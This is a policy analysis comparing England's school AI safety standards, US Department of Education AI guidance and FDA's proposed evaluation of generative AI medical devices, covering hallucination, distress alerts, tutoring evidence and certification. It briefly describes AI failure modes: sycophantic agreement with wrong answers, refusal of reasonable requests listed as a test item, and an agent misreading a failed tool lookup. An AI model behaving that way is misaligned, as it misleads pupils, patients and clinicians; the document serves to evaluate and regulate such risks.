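Schools' own duties come mainly from the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education*, the statutory guidance on safeguarding, England's term for protecting children from harm. In every school, a staff member called the designated safeguarding lead takes charge of such concerns. Irwin Mitchell's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2025* noted that the 2025 edition added a link to the department's guidance on generative AI. The 2026 edition, in force since September 1, goes further.

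*Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026), a summary by the online safety organization SWGfL, lists the changes to the guidance. Schools must review their filtering and monitoring at least once every academic year and keep a record of the checks. A named senior leader must carry out the review with support from the safeguarding lead and IT staff. The department also now counts harmful interactions with chatbots and AI companions among the risks to children online. It refers schools to the product safety standards for help with filtering and monitoring, but calls them by their old name, "expectations". According to Irwin Mitchell's *KCSIE 2026* (2026), all staff must read the first part of the guidance, including those who don't work directly with children and could previously read a shorter version.

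The reference gives schools a reason to ask suppliers about the product standards, but it doesn't bind the suppliers. The table lists the duties from the product standards, the policy paper and the safeguarding guidance.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Build in filtering and activity logs; assess risks; test with realistic users and retest new versions; detect distress and send alerts; handle complaints; publish a mental health crisis protocol |
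| School | Enter the safeguarding lead's contact details during setup; review filtering and monitoring every year; record the checks; train staff |
| Safeguarding lead | Receive high-risk alerts and respond to them; understand the filtering and monitoring systems; support the yearly review |
| Teacher | Review reports on each pupil's use; approve some switches to modes that give full solutions; give a reason for overriding a time limit; check the accuracy of AI content before using it |

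Suppliers have by far the most duties, which makes sense because they can change the product and teachers can't. But several of these duties create work for other people. The department wants products to report how long each pupil uses them, how much thinking the pupil hands over and how emotionally engaged the pupil is. If these reports came weekly, a teacher with 150 pupils who spent one minute on each report would need two and a half hours a week. For reports on prohibited content, the department asks suppliers to avoid "too much burden on local supervisors", but it doesn't specify how much burden is acceptable.

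### An alert about a distressed pupil

The Department for Education's list of signs of distress includes using an AI product late at night, asking it for help far more often than usual, refusing to end a session, and saying that no one will help. It also includes mentions of self-harm, references to conditions such as depression, and negative emotional language.

The tutor should first respond in "non-validating and non-pathologising" language, meaning it shouldn't endorse what she believes about herself or treat her as ill. It should direct her to people who can help, such as a teacher, her family or a crisis service, and it mustn't encourage secrecy. The department then describes a tiered response. In a mild case the product might only suggest a support page, but in a more serious one it should alert the safeguarding lead.

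The alert can reach the safeguarding lead because the school had to enter the lead's contact details during setup, and the product had to confirm them before anyone could use it. From this point on, the lead has to act. A teacher may later see a report that the girl's level of personal engagement was high, but it shouldn't directly disclose what she wrote.

The most obvious weakness is response time. High-risk alerts should arrive "within an agreed timescale", which leaves the supplier and the school to set the limit. The lead is probably asleep at 11 p.m., and the standards don't call for a deputy or for cover at night and in the holidays, even though night-time use is one of the signs products should look for. A school would do well to ask about this before signing a contract.

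False alarms are a less obvious problem. If ten of a school's 1,000 pupils were in serious distress in a given week, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would produce nine real alerts and about 50 false ones. Only about 15% of the alerts would be real, and a safeguarding lead who had opened a dozen false ones might well put off opening the next. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more children in distress. The department does not set an acceptable rate for either kind of error.

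In June, before the certification plans, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reported that tutors already feared a lack of human oversight in the department's own AI tutoring program, which aims to help disadvantaged pupils.

### Do hints work better than answers?

Under the most prescriptive of the new rules, products shouldn't give final answers or full solutions by default. They should start with hints or partial steps, ask the pupil to try, and show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". Before a pupil moves to a mode where full solutions are easier to get, the product should add some friction or ask for a teacher's approval. This rule can be compared with a large experiment.

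Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The trial took place in fall 2023 at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 ninth- to eleventh-grade classrooms. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a randomized design with four 90-minute mathematics sessions. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' university, one group practiced with GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and guided students with hints. A control group had only the usual resources, such as the textbook.

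KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than the control group but scored 17% worse on a test without AI. Those with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well as the control group on the test. If control students had solved 20 practice problems and scored 60 points, the GPT Base group would have solved about 30 and scored 50, and the GPT Tutor group would have solved about 45 and scored 60. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggested that students had used GPT-4 as a "crutch".

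This trial is good evidence against giving pupils an unrestricted chatbot for homework. It also supports the department's wish for products to report when pupils let the AI do their thinking, because a teacher who saw only practice scores would have thought both AI groups were doing very well. The trial gives little support for buying a hint-giving tutor in the hope of better exam results. Students who used GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but the test did not show that they learned more than students with a textbook.

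The trial also can't isolate the effect of the hints, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in its teacher input as well, and either could have prevented the drop. The trial didn't test the department's other measures, such as teacher approval. It is also unclear how a product would recognize a genuine attempt, since a pupil who wants the answer can type any number into the box. Four sessions with a 2023 model at one school are weak evidence for a rule covering every subject and age group, even if the rule is a sensible default.

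Later research has mostly strengthened the case against unrestricted use. Microsoft sells general-purpose AI tools, but its 2025 review of other studies, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, found that such tools can harm critical thinking when they lack teaching safeguards, and that overdependence can impair memory. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning. Neither paper shows whether hints produce more learning than ordinary practice.

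Alp Sungu, one of the Turkish trial's researchers, has since studied teachers. FutureEd reports that *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a Turkish private school chain in the spring of 2025. Sungu thinks that teachers may be using AI to replace their own work, "with very minimal interaction", and that the resulting materials aren't good enough. If he is right, the department has a gap to fill, because its rules on cognitive development apply only to products for pupils, and a lesson-planning tool can give a teacher a finished lesson at the first request.

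### Responsibility for a model the supplier doesn't control

When a failure comes from the foundation model, the supplier may not be able to fix the cause. The Department for Education says that some standards "need to be met further up the supply chain", but that the suppliers that work directly with schools are responsible for assuring that this happens. In 2025, the department assigned this responsibility to "the systems and tools", which can't be held responsible, so the new wording at least identifies a company that a school can contact.

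A good argument for this arrangement is that the supplier is the only party that deals with both the school and the model company, and a school could hardly negotiate with OpenAI or Google by itself. Similarly, a toy manufacturer is responsible for the paint on its toys even if it bought the paint from someone else.

Some standards are easier for suppliers to meet than others. Suppliers control activity logs, time limits, contact details and avatars, which are part of their own software. To make a tutor give hints instead of answers, a supplier can instruct the model to withhold the answer and have a second program check each reply before the pupil sees it. Sycophancy is harder to prevent. A supplier could give its tutor 300 wrong answers from pupils and count how many it accepts. If the tutor accepts too many, the supplier can rewrite the instructions or switch models, but it probably can't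 make the model company retrain. A supplier may also be unable to guarantee word-for-word repeatability, because the fix that Thinking Machines demonstrated has to run on the model company's servers.

So suppliers can measure and reduce these behaviors, but they can't promise to eliminate them. Yet the department sets an absolute rule that products "do not use" sycophancy. Probably no product based on a current language model complies with that rule if it is read literally. A maximum rate on a published test would sound less impressive but be easier to enforce. The department could also ask suppliers to negotiate contracts that give them advance notice of model changes, which would make the retesting rule much more useful.

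For now, suppliers largely judge for themselves whether their products meet the standards. Teachmate (2026), which says that more than 380,000 educators use its platform, published a table of how it meets each standard nine days after the update. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had worked with the department on developing the standards. Urquhart, of the online lesson provider Oak, went further in a piece titled *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards*. These companies may well be right, but a school can't tell from a supplier's own table. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools already in schools would not yet meet the new sections. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten education platforms, told Parliament that assurance based on documents doesn't show whether a system is safe in real use,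 and called for independent audits of how systems behave.

### The proposed certification scheme

The government initially resisted anything firmer. According to 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*, the government rejected amendments to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that called for clear standards for classroom technology, and said only that it would "consider consulting" on certification for generative AI tools.

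Ministers now plan to go further by certifying education technology. Kenney (2026), in *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*, reported the plan on October 8, when it was still unclear whether companies would have to take part. A consultation gave the details a month later. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reported on November 10 that the department would run the scheme itself and that ministers may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join. The proposal followed a report in which the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found recurring compliance gaps. The scheme would cover much more than generative AI, including filtering tools and the systems that schools use to manage their records. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) also lists AI tutoring tools and platforms for pupils with special educational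 needs.

Certification could end suppliers' reliance on assessing their own products, provided that the department tests the products and doesn't merely read the suppliers' paperwork. The department's job would then be more like FDA's, and it would need staff who can judge technical evidence. Certification is less likely to solve the problem of accuracy. Lucas reports that the scheme will focus on whether products meet safety requirements, and the existing safety standards have no accuracy requirement. Updates are also a problem, because a certificate for one version of a product is weak evidence about the next. Powell, in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone*, similarly says that an existing accreditation scheme for school filters is "not a guarantee" and that schools still need to test and review what they use.

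The proposals are still open to change, and ministers have not been entirely consistent about them. On November 3, Tes' *Danger of edtech 'Wild West' for schools, warns minister* (2026) reported that the education minister Paul Waugh was working on a code of practice for education technology. Two weeks later, Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reported that Waugh opposed the use of AI chatbots in schools. The department's standards, however, cover products including chatbots and personal tutors. Waugh's position is compatible with the standards if he meant general-purpose chatbots and not products designed for schools, but head teachers who have bought AI tutors would want the department to confirm this.

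## US Department of Education guidance from 2023 to 2025

The US Department of Education gave duties to teachers in a May 2023 report and to the leaders of school districts, the local bodies that run most public schools, in an October 2024 toolkit, whereas England's Department for Education gave most of the duties in its guidance to suppliers. In July 2025 the US department sent a letter mainly about which AI products schools could buy with federal money. All three US documents are guidance, not law.

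### Humans in the loop

The U.S. Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (2023) appeared about six months after ChatGPT, but much of it concerns older technology. The department held its listening sessions in June and August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and unfair bias was a central concern in each. The report therefore devotes far more space to software that steers some students into easier work than to software that generates false information.

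The department described hallucination early and fairly well. It warned that AI might create "false facts" when choosing history readings, and it explained that a chatbot writes an essay by adding one likely word at a time. A teacher could have worked out from this explanation that a second answer might differ from the first, but the department didn't say so. It also called foundation models "brittle", meaning they do badly when the context changes. It didn't mention sycophancy or changes after a model update.

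The department's main remedy for AI's limits was to keep "humans in the loop". It said people should help notice and interpret patterns in students' work, and teachers should make the major decisions about instruction. It compared this to riding an electric bike, where the rider stays in control with less effort, and contrasted it with a robot vacuum cleaner that works unsupervised. The comparison makes oversight seem a little easier than it is, because a false answer can read just like a true one and so is harder to notice than a bike veering off course.

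Under this plan, teachers in the classroom were to teach students to use chatbots safely, monitor that use and step in when something went wrong. When planning lessons, they were to look for flaws in AI-written plans and work out with colleagues which prompts were effective. They were also to help design, choose and evaluate products before their schools used them.

The department admitted that all this could create more work. It also cited a McKinsey report suggesting that AI could cut teachers' preparation from 11 hours a week to six. If a product made one recommendation a day for each of a teacher's 150 students, and the teacher spent 20 seconds checking each, that would take 50 minutes a day, or more than four of the five hours saved each week. The department advised particular care with decisions that have serious consequences, such as course placement and discipline, but it didn't say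 how much checking other decisions needed.

The department was also aware of automation bias. It cited research in which people in a simulated fire followed a robot's instructions even after hearing that the robot was broken, and even when the advice was obviously wrong. The department concluded that teachers would need training and support. That seems right, but just telling teachers that AI makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough, since the people in the simulation had received about as clear a warning as anyone could give.

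### Fifteen practices for district leaders

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the department to produce resources on AI within a year. The department responded in 2024 with *Empowering Education Leaders*, a toolkit of more than 70 pages in ten modules.

The toolkit lists hallucination among the risks of AI, with examples such as "historical figures who never existed" and wrong answers to math problems. It also improves on the 2023 explanation of errors. The department recommended that teachers learn about the "associative, statistical, and probabilistic nature of machine learning" so they would understand why AI is sometimes wrong.

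The department came closest to describing run-to-run variation in a passage about privacy. It warned that an AI product might make up a new dialogue that draws personal information out of a student, even if no dialogue in the supplier's demonstration had done so. The department applied this reasoning only to privacy, but it also applies to accuracy, since a tutor that explains fractions well in a demonstration may explain them badly in class.

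Most of the new duties come from a list of 15 practices that the department adapted from the White House budget office's rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The department asks district leaders to assess a product's likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and get an independent evaluation. They should then monitor it for "degradation", review it after significant modifications, train its users to resist automation bias, and let people appeal against its decisions or opt out. This monitoring handles model updates better than England's standards do, because a district that keeps testing can detect changes the supplier never announced.

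None of the toolkit's modules covers sycophancy, although Sharma and colleagues had written about it a year earlier. The department observed in the toolkit that newer AI agents can automate longer processes and so do more damage if nobody manages the risks, but it didn't explain how an early mistake can carry over into later steps.

A bigger problem is the amount of work. In the toolkit's sample plan for a first year, a district's IT staff identify the 12 AI tools that teachers and students use most. Applying all 15 practices to each tool would mean 180 tasks, several of them ongoing. The department meant the practices mainly for uses that affect people's rights or safety, which shortens the list, but its examples of higher-risk uses include ordinary ones such as detecting cheating and projecting students' progress. A federal agency may have enough staff for this work, but a district with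 three schools probably doesn't.

Testing would also miss many products, because district leaders can't test tools they don't know are in use. The department expected AI to enter schools more often through updates to existing software, or through teachers and students adopting it on their own, than through formal purchases.

The department wrote that it was "too much to ask teachers" to carry the burden alone, and that leaders should remember the limits of what anyone can do with an existing workload.

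### A letter about grant money

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on AI in schools. According to Education Week (2025), it required the education secretary to issue guidance on using federal grants for AI. This partly explains why the guidance was much narrower than the department's previous text. The department, which had by then closed its education technology office, published the guidance on July 22 as a "Dear Colleague Letter" to current and future grantees.

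The U.S. Department of Education said in a press release that grantees could spend federal money on AI if they followed the laws and rules for each grant. Campus Technology's *ED Issues Guidance on the Use of Federal Grant Funds* (2025) lists the three main uses as instructional materials, tutoring, and advice on colleges and careers.

The letter also has five principles for responsible use, which Dowd (2025), in *Guidance on the Use of Federal Grant Funds*, summarized for colleges. The State of North Dakota's *Using Federal Funds to Support AI in Education*, a one-page digest for schools, explains them roughly as follows:

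- Educator-led: AI supports teachers, tutors, advisers and school leaders.
- Ethical: Students learn to evaluate AI and use it appropriately.
- Accessible: Students, families and staff with disabilities can use the products.
- Transparent and explainable: Parents and other people with a stake in the decision understand how the systems function.
- Data-protective: Schools comply with federal privacy laws, including the main law on student records.

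None of the five principles covers accuracy or consistency. The ethical principle comes closest, because students who evaluate AI may catch some of its errors, but they are also the people least likely to know the right answer. The department's press release mentions privacy, social media and parental involvement, but not hallucination, variation or testing.

The permitted purchases in North Dakota's digest also include predictive models that identify students who need more support. In 2024, the department had classified predicting students' outcomes as a higher-risk use. The two positions are compatible because the department considered such predictions less risky, in its toolkit, when schools used them to offer tutoring than when they used them to punish students. But a district leader who relied on the digest would not see the department's warning about these predictions.

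### What "explainable" can mean for a language model

In its 2023 report, the department wanted AI to be "explainable," meaning that a teacher should know how a model analyzed one student's work and why it recommended a particular next step. Simple software can provide such explanations. The department described products that look only at a student's last three math problems. Such a product could show that it assigned easier work because the student got two of the three wrong, and a teacher who knew the student had been ill could overrule it.

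A language model's output comes from an enormous number of calculations rather than a stated rule, and even its makers can't fully account for why it gave a particular essay a C. It can write an explanation on request, but the explanation may be a hallucination. Agreement with human markers doesn't explain the grade either. The department noted that people and essay-scoring software may give similar grades based on different features of an essay, and that an essay's length can skew the software's grades.

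The department wrote in 2023 that a model's inability to explain its actions "will not suffice for teaching". Taken literally, this would rule out language models for any decision about a student. Its later requests were easier to meet. In the 2024 toolkit, it asked district leaders for plain-language information on how developers had trained and tested a product. By 2025, if North Dakota's digest is reliable, the department asked only that parents understand how the systems function. A supplier could arguably meet that request with a leaflet saying that chatbots predict the next word, but this describes every chatbot and would not help a parent asking about a grade.

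A more useful standard between these extremes is for suppliers to keep a record of the student's work, the instructions to the model, any documents the product looked up and the model version, and to test the model's stated reasons. Suppose a marking tool gives an essay a C and gives lack of evidence as the reason. The supplier could add good evidence to the essay and run both versions ten times, since a single grade might have changed anyway. The stated reason is probably real if the original gets a C nine times and the new version gets a B eight times, but it looks doubtful if both get a C nine times. This test would help the teacher judge whether the feedback is worth passing on to the student, though it wouldn't show how the model works internally.

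### Buying an AI tutor under each text

A school district superintendent who wanted to buy an AI math tutor would have found very different help in each text.

The department's 2023 report advised school districts to insist that teachers be able to see an AI tutor's recommendations and override them. It also said that older tutoring software, which follows a model of how experts solve problems, had done well across many studies. But it gave districts no test to run on a new product. It called on policymakers to make developers disclose which models they use. Until they did, a superintendent could only ask the supplier for that information.

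The toolkit was much more practical. It warned that new tutors based on generative AI might lack features that had made older ones work, such as information about common misconceptions and the ability to step in exactly where a student goes wrong. A superintendent could raise these points with a supplier and ask for evidence at one of the four levels in federal education law, which range from randomized experiments to a well-reasoned case. If the product added a chatbot to software the district already used, the superintendent could compare classes with and without the chatbot. If the supplier refused to answer questions because of trade secrets, the department suggested looking at other products.

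They still wouldn't have known how many math problems to test, how often to repeat each one, or whether to reject a tutor that got 5% of them wrong.

The letter confirmed that a federal grant could pay for the tutor. This is useful because a district that is unsure whether a purchase is legal may not make it. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce cites the federal guidance in telling districts which grants can support AI, including Title I-A, the main program for schools with many low-income students. But the five principles would not help a superintendent find out whether the tutor teaches math correctly.

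### The grant priority on AI

On the day before the letter, the department proposed a grant priority on AI. It published the final version, *Final Priority and Definitions* (U.S. Department of Education, 2026), on April 13, 2026, and the priority took effect a month later. The secretary can attach it to existing grant competitions as a requirement for applicants, an advantage in scoring or merely an invitation. It is not a mandate or a new program, as Bailey (2026) explains in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*.

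After more than 300 people and organizations commented on the proposal, the department added support for training teachers in age-appropriate ways to teach about AI, including how to consider students' safety when choosing tools. It also added the word "ethical" to the part about using AI. The Council for Exceptional Children (2026) reported that the department also added a clause on designing lessons that work for all learners.

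The department rejected most requests for firm requirements. One commenter wanted AI projects to document their data sources, limitations and biases when the AI affected high-stakes decisions such as grading and placement. This would have given districts something close to a usable explanation. The department replied that its 2025 letter "addresses many of these issues" and that new documentation rules would duplicate existing ones. Neither reason is very convincing. The letter offers principles, not requirements, and the existing rules the department cited as examples cover copyright, data rights and access to records. A school couldn't use those rules to find out how often an AI tutor is wrong.

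The department also declined to set federal safety requirements, which it thought states and local bodies were best placed to decide. Bailey notes that this left out parental consent, cybersecurity standards and transparency about how companies train their models. He also argues that the priority suits an earlier generation of chatbots, not AI agents that can work for hours by themselves. He has a point, since a rule that an educator should lead is much harder to follow when the software has taken 50 actions before the educator checks them.

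### Should federal guidance be short and permissive?

The department's preference for local decisions has a long history in American education, as its 2023 report acknowledged. A short letter also gets read and is easy to pass on. North Dakota fit the guidance onto one page, and a law firm's alert, AALRR's *Dear Colleague Letter Issued by U.S. Department of Education* (2025), explained it to school districts eight days after it came out. Few principals have time for a 70-page toolkit, and its remarks on products and prices would need updating.

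The freedom to decide is little use to a district that doesn't know enough to decide well. The department warned in 2023 that local leaders were finding it hard to make informed decisions about AI. Leaving the testing to districts also duplicates work. If 500 districts each spent 40 hours testing the same AI tutor, they would spend 20,000 hours, and many would still try too few problems to find its rarer faults. The department could test the tutor once, much more thoroughly, and publish the results without telling anyone what to buy. Companies might also welcome this, since Bailey points out that leaving "age-appropriate" undefined fragments the market for labs that build AI for schools.

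Error rates and product names go out of date quickly, but more general warnings can last. A 2023 warning that a chatbot may give two students different answers would still be correct. The department could put several such warnings in a short letter and leave every decision to the districts. It could suggest, for example, that districts give an AI tutor the same 20 math problems five times each before paying for it.

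## The US Food and Drug Administration on generative AI in medical devices

### The 2024 briefing

FDA described run-to-run variation more directly than either education department did. In its November 2024 briefing for its advisory committee on digital health, FDA wrote that companies may intend generative products to give "variable outputs for the same inputs". It also warned that slightly rephrasing a request can change the response, and that a device's foundation model may change while the device is in use. The briefing also covers hallucination, so it includes four of the six behaviors on the checklist, leaving out sycophancy and the errors that agents carry forward.

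The FDA defined hallucination as erroneous or false content that a model generates to fulfill a user's prompt. This definition doesn't cover omissions, which matter in medicine. If a model summarizes a consultation and leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy, every sentence in the summary may still be true.

In the FDA's example, a product that summarizes a conversation between a doctor and a patient might insert a diagnosis that neither of them raised. The error could harm the patient. It also creates a legal problem, because whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. Software for diagnosing disease is generally a device, while software for summarizing conversations may not be. A hallucination can therefore make a product function like a device even though its maker didn't intend it to.

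FDA suggested that the complexity of the models and the enormous amount of training data can contribute to hallucination. It added that generative models can also produce false output because they create new material, sometimes with deliberate variation. Neither explanation is wrong, but research published the following year by Kalai and colleagues points to more basic causes. In their account, models can't work out rare facts from patterns and standard tests reward guessing, neither of which depends on a model being complex. A manufacturer that relied on FDA's explanation might switch to a small model trained only on medical texts and expect the false answers to stop, but that model would still have to guess about a drug interaction that its training text mentioned once.

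FDA's older vocabulary doesn't fit generative models well. Its glossary defines a "locked" model as one that gives the same output for the same input every time and doesn't change with use. A company can freeze every parameter in a generative model, so that it doesn't change with use, and still get different answers to the same question. The definition doesn't make clear whether a frozen chatbot counts as locked. This would matter to a manufacturer because, at the time of the briefing, FDA had never authorized an unlocked AI device.

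The briefing is much clearer about responsibility. The FDA pointed to its existing guidance on off-the-shelf software. Under that guidance, a manufacturer that builds on someone else's program gives up control over the program's development but remains responsible for the safety of the device. The FDA also listed details that a manufacturer might have to supply before sale, including any instructions built into the product and the temperature setting, which neither education department has asked suppliers for.

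### A discussion paper with 26 questions

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* puts the number of AI devices authorized since 1995 at about 1,450. Most of them went through the "510(k)" process, which may not suit generative AI. It requires the manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. FDA wrote in 2024 that a generative device would probably raise different safety questions from an older device with the same purpose, which would make equivalence hard to show.

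Sources disagree about whether FDA has authorized any generative device. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that it had not. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) names one, a product from UpDoc that FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get through FDA review, describes the product as a conversational language model wrapped around a fixed medical protocol. The disagreement may be about whether such a product counts as generative when the protocol makes the medical decisions.

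On August 18, 2026, FDA published a 30-page discussion paper, with 26 numbered questions, on regulating medical devices that use generative AI. The paper isn't guidance, even in draft, so manufacturers can't comply with it or violate it. It is so detailed that it's easy to mistake for guidance, and Innolitics notes that one specialist news service initially called it draft guidance.

Formal guidance may be a long way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, with the main guidance following years later. In the meantime, FDA made policy through its decisions on individual products. If it does so again, companies will learn what FDA expects partly from what it approves, and hospitals may have even less information.

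### Why testing a sample may not be enough

Conventional device software accepts a limited range of inputs, such as a certain type of scan, and produces a fixed kind of output, whereas a generative device may accept anything a patient types. Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA's view that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not be appropriate for generative devices.

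The number of possible inputs grows very quickly with the number of questions a device asks. A device that asked a patient 20 yes-or-no questions could receive 2^20, or about a million, different sets of answers, and one that accepted free text could receive far more.

Sampling can estimate a device's error rate even when the number of possible inputs is huge. If a manufacturer tests 1,000 cases drawn at random from real use and finds errors in 2% of them, the true error rate is probably within about one percentage point of that. Before sale, though, there is no real use to draw from, so the manufacturer has to guess what patients will ask. A sample can also miss rare dangers. If one input in 10,000 leads to fatal advice, a test of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999^1000). A device that answered a million questions a year would give that advice about 100 times.

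FDA proposes evaluating a device roughly as medicine evaluates a doctor. Licensing bodies can't test a doctor on every possible patient, so they set examinations, require supervised practice and continue to assess the doctor's work. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, published by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports that FDA cited two recent studies that found generative AI too broad, adaptive and opaque for the current rules and recommended this approach.

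The comparison with doctors has a serious weakness. We can learn a lot about a doctor from an exam of a few hundred questions because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can manage a complicated case of kidney failure can almost certainly add up a patient's daily fluid intake. Language models don't reliably follow this pattern, as DeepSeek-V3's trouble with counting letters showed, so a model's high score on hard questions is weaker evidence that it can answer easy ones than a doctor's would be.

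The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers, would prefer FDA to test particular tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognizing an emergency. This seems right, and FDA's proposed tests already partly do this.

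### The two-axis grid

FDA would decide how much evidence to ask for by placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis shows how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions:

- information that doesn't direct the user, such as a score for the risk of heart disease;
- information that directs an action, such as strong advice to go to an emergency room;
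- action under a health professional's supervision;
- fully autonomous action.

The other axis shows how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that tells people with diabetes how to adjust their long-acting insulin. The chatbot only gives information, so it is in the second position on the first axis. But a wrong dose of insulin can kill, so it is near the top of the second axis. FDA uses insulin adjustment as an example of high-risk information. The agency is also considering a higher position for products that patients use directly, because patients may not recognize a wrong answer. Adding "talk to your doctor" to each reply wouldn't lower the chatbot's position.

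A second company sells software that drafts an antibiotic prescription after a positive test for strep throat and sends it to a doctor for approval. This software takes action, so it is further along the first axis than the chatbot. But the test has already confirmed the infection, and the likely harm from a mistake is smaller. FDA considers even autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

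The chatbot could reasonably need more evidence than the prescribing software, even though it only talks. A rule that software is safe as long as a human takes the final action would wrongly rate the chatbot as the safer of the two.

The grid also accounts for conversations that change direction. The insulin chatbot might begin by explaining what insulin does and end by telling someone to take four more units. FDA is considering assessing such products over realistic conversations rather than single answers, which is sensible given Laban and colleagues' results.

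*FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), from the law firm Hall Render, describes FDA's interest in two kinds of error by devices that advise people on whether to seek care: sending people who don't need it and failing to send people who do. A device that sent everyone with chest pain to the hospital would miss none of the heart attacks among them, but it would cause much needless anxiety and expense, and people might eventually ignore its advice.

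The Chamber supports the grid but argues that two people could still place the same product differently. For example, one might read "many people with these symptoms see a doctor within a day" as information and the other as a direction. The Chamber wants objective criteria with worked examples. It also worries that a small change in a product's description could greatly increase its regulatory burden, and that companies would design products to avoid this. Covington adds that FDA hasn't explained how the grid relates to the three risk classes it already uses to regulate devices. Until FDA fills these gaps, companies can use the grid to think about risk but not to determine what evidence to collect.

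The Chamber is less convincing when it asks FDA not to presume that products for patients carry more risk. It argues that FDA should instead consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it, but products for patients often lack that review.

### The ten benchmark elements

In the first stage of testing, which FDA calls "device benchmarking", the manufacturer would run large numbers of test cases without involving patients. It would test the finished product, not just the foundation model inside it, because instructions, filters and document searches can all change the output. The table shows the ten elements as Innolitics summarizes them. FDA would choose among them according to a device's purpose and risk.

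| Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Recognizing danger | Time taken to spot an emergency; false reassurance; sending too few or too many people for care |
| Staying within scope | Manipulative prompts; conversations that drift; refusal of reasonable requests |
| Calibration and deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated information; deferring to clinicians |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines; drug interactions; special groups of patients |
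| Gathering information | Follow-up questions; missed diagnoses; settling on an answer too early |
| Numbers and measurements | Doses by weight or kidney function; unit conversions; implausible values |
| Communication | Health literacy; empathy; coercive language; automation bias |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs; paraphrases; order of information; long conversations |
| Performance across groups | Demographics; dialects and accents; literacy |
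| Agent behavior | Safe planning; recognition of errors in other software; human approval before irreversible steps |

Calibration means that a device's confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 200 answers with 90% confidence and 150 of them are correct, it is right only 75% of the time and is badly overconfident. England's education department bans "unjustified confidence" without giving a way to measure it, and a calibration test would provide one. But a device that gave every answer 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated and still wouldn't help a doctor find the wrong 30%.

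The reproducibility element covers both variation between runs and sensitivity to wording. If a device handles a case correctly 90% of the time, a single run has a 10% chance of producing an error. Five runs have a 41% chance of producing at least one, and 20 runs have an 88% chance. A manufacturer with a fixed budget must therefore choose between testing more cases and repeating each case more often. For the insulin chatbot, repetition deserves a large share of the budget because a patient may well ask the same question every week.

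FDA would test whether an agent detects when one of its tools fails. For example, an agent preparing clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke patient might first look up whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make the treatment dangerous. If the lookup fails and returns an empty list, the agent might treat the empty list as meaning that the patient takes none. A doctor reviewing the treatment before approving it would catch the mistake only if the agent showed that the lookup had failed. Covington reports that FDA proposes no separate framework for agents but asks whether they need extra evaluation and oversight.

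No element on Innolitics' list specifically addresses sycophancy. The tests for false reassurance come closest, since a device that tells a worried patient what they want to hear could miss an emergency. But a device might also agree too readily with a doctor's mistaken diagnosis. A manufacturer could easily test for this by giving the device the same case with and without the doctor's mistaken diagnosis.

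FDA also wants the graders, including any language model that grades the answers, to be independent of both the manufacturer and the foundation model's developer. This is a much stronger safeguard than the self-assessment that English schools mostly rely on. Independence matters because public benchmarks are unreliable in several ways, which Innolitics says FDA acknowledges. For example, a model may have seen the questions during training, so a high score could reflect memory.

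Lenz (2026), an expert in device regulation, says in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA leaves a more basic gap by not explaining how manufacturers should work out what a generative device must achieve, which they need to know to set a passing score. Lenz argues that FDA should have addressed this before discussing risk and testing methods. This is a strong point, because a list of ten tests is little help in judging safety until someone decides what result would keep a device off the market.

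### Five ways to confirm a device in clinical settings

After benchmarking, a manufacturer would confirm that the device works in conditions closer to real care. Innolitics lists five methods for doing this, in order of increasing rigor and patient exposure.

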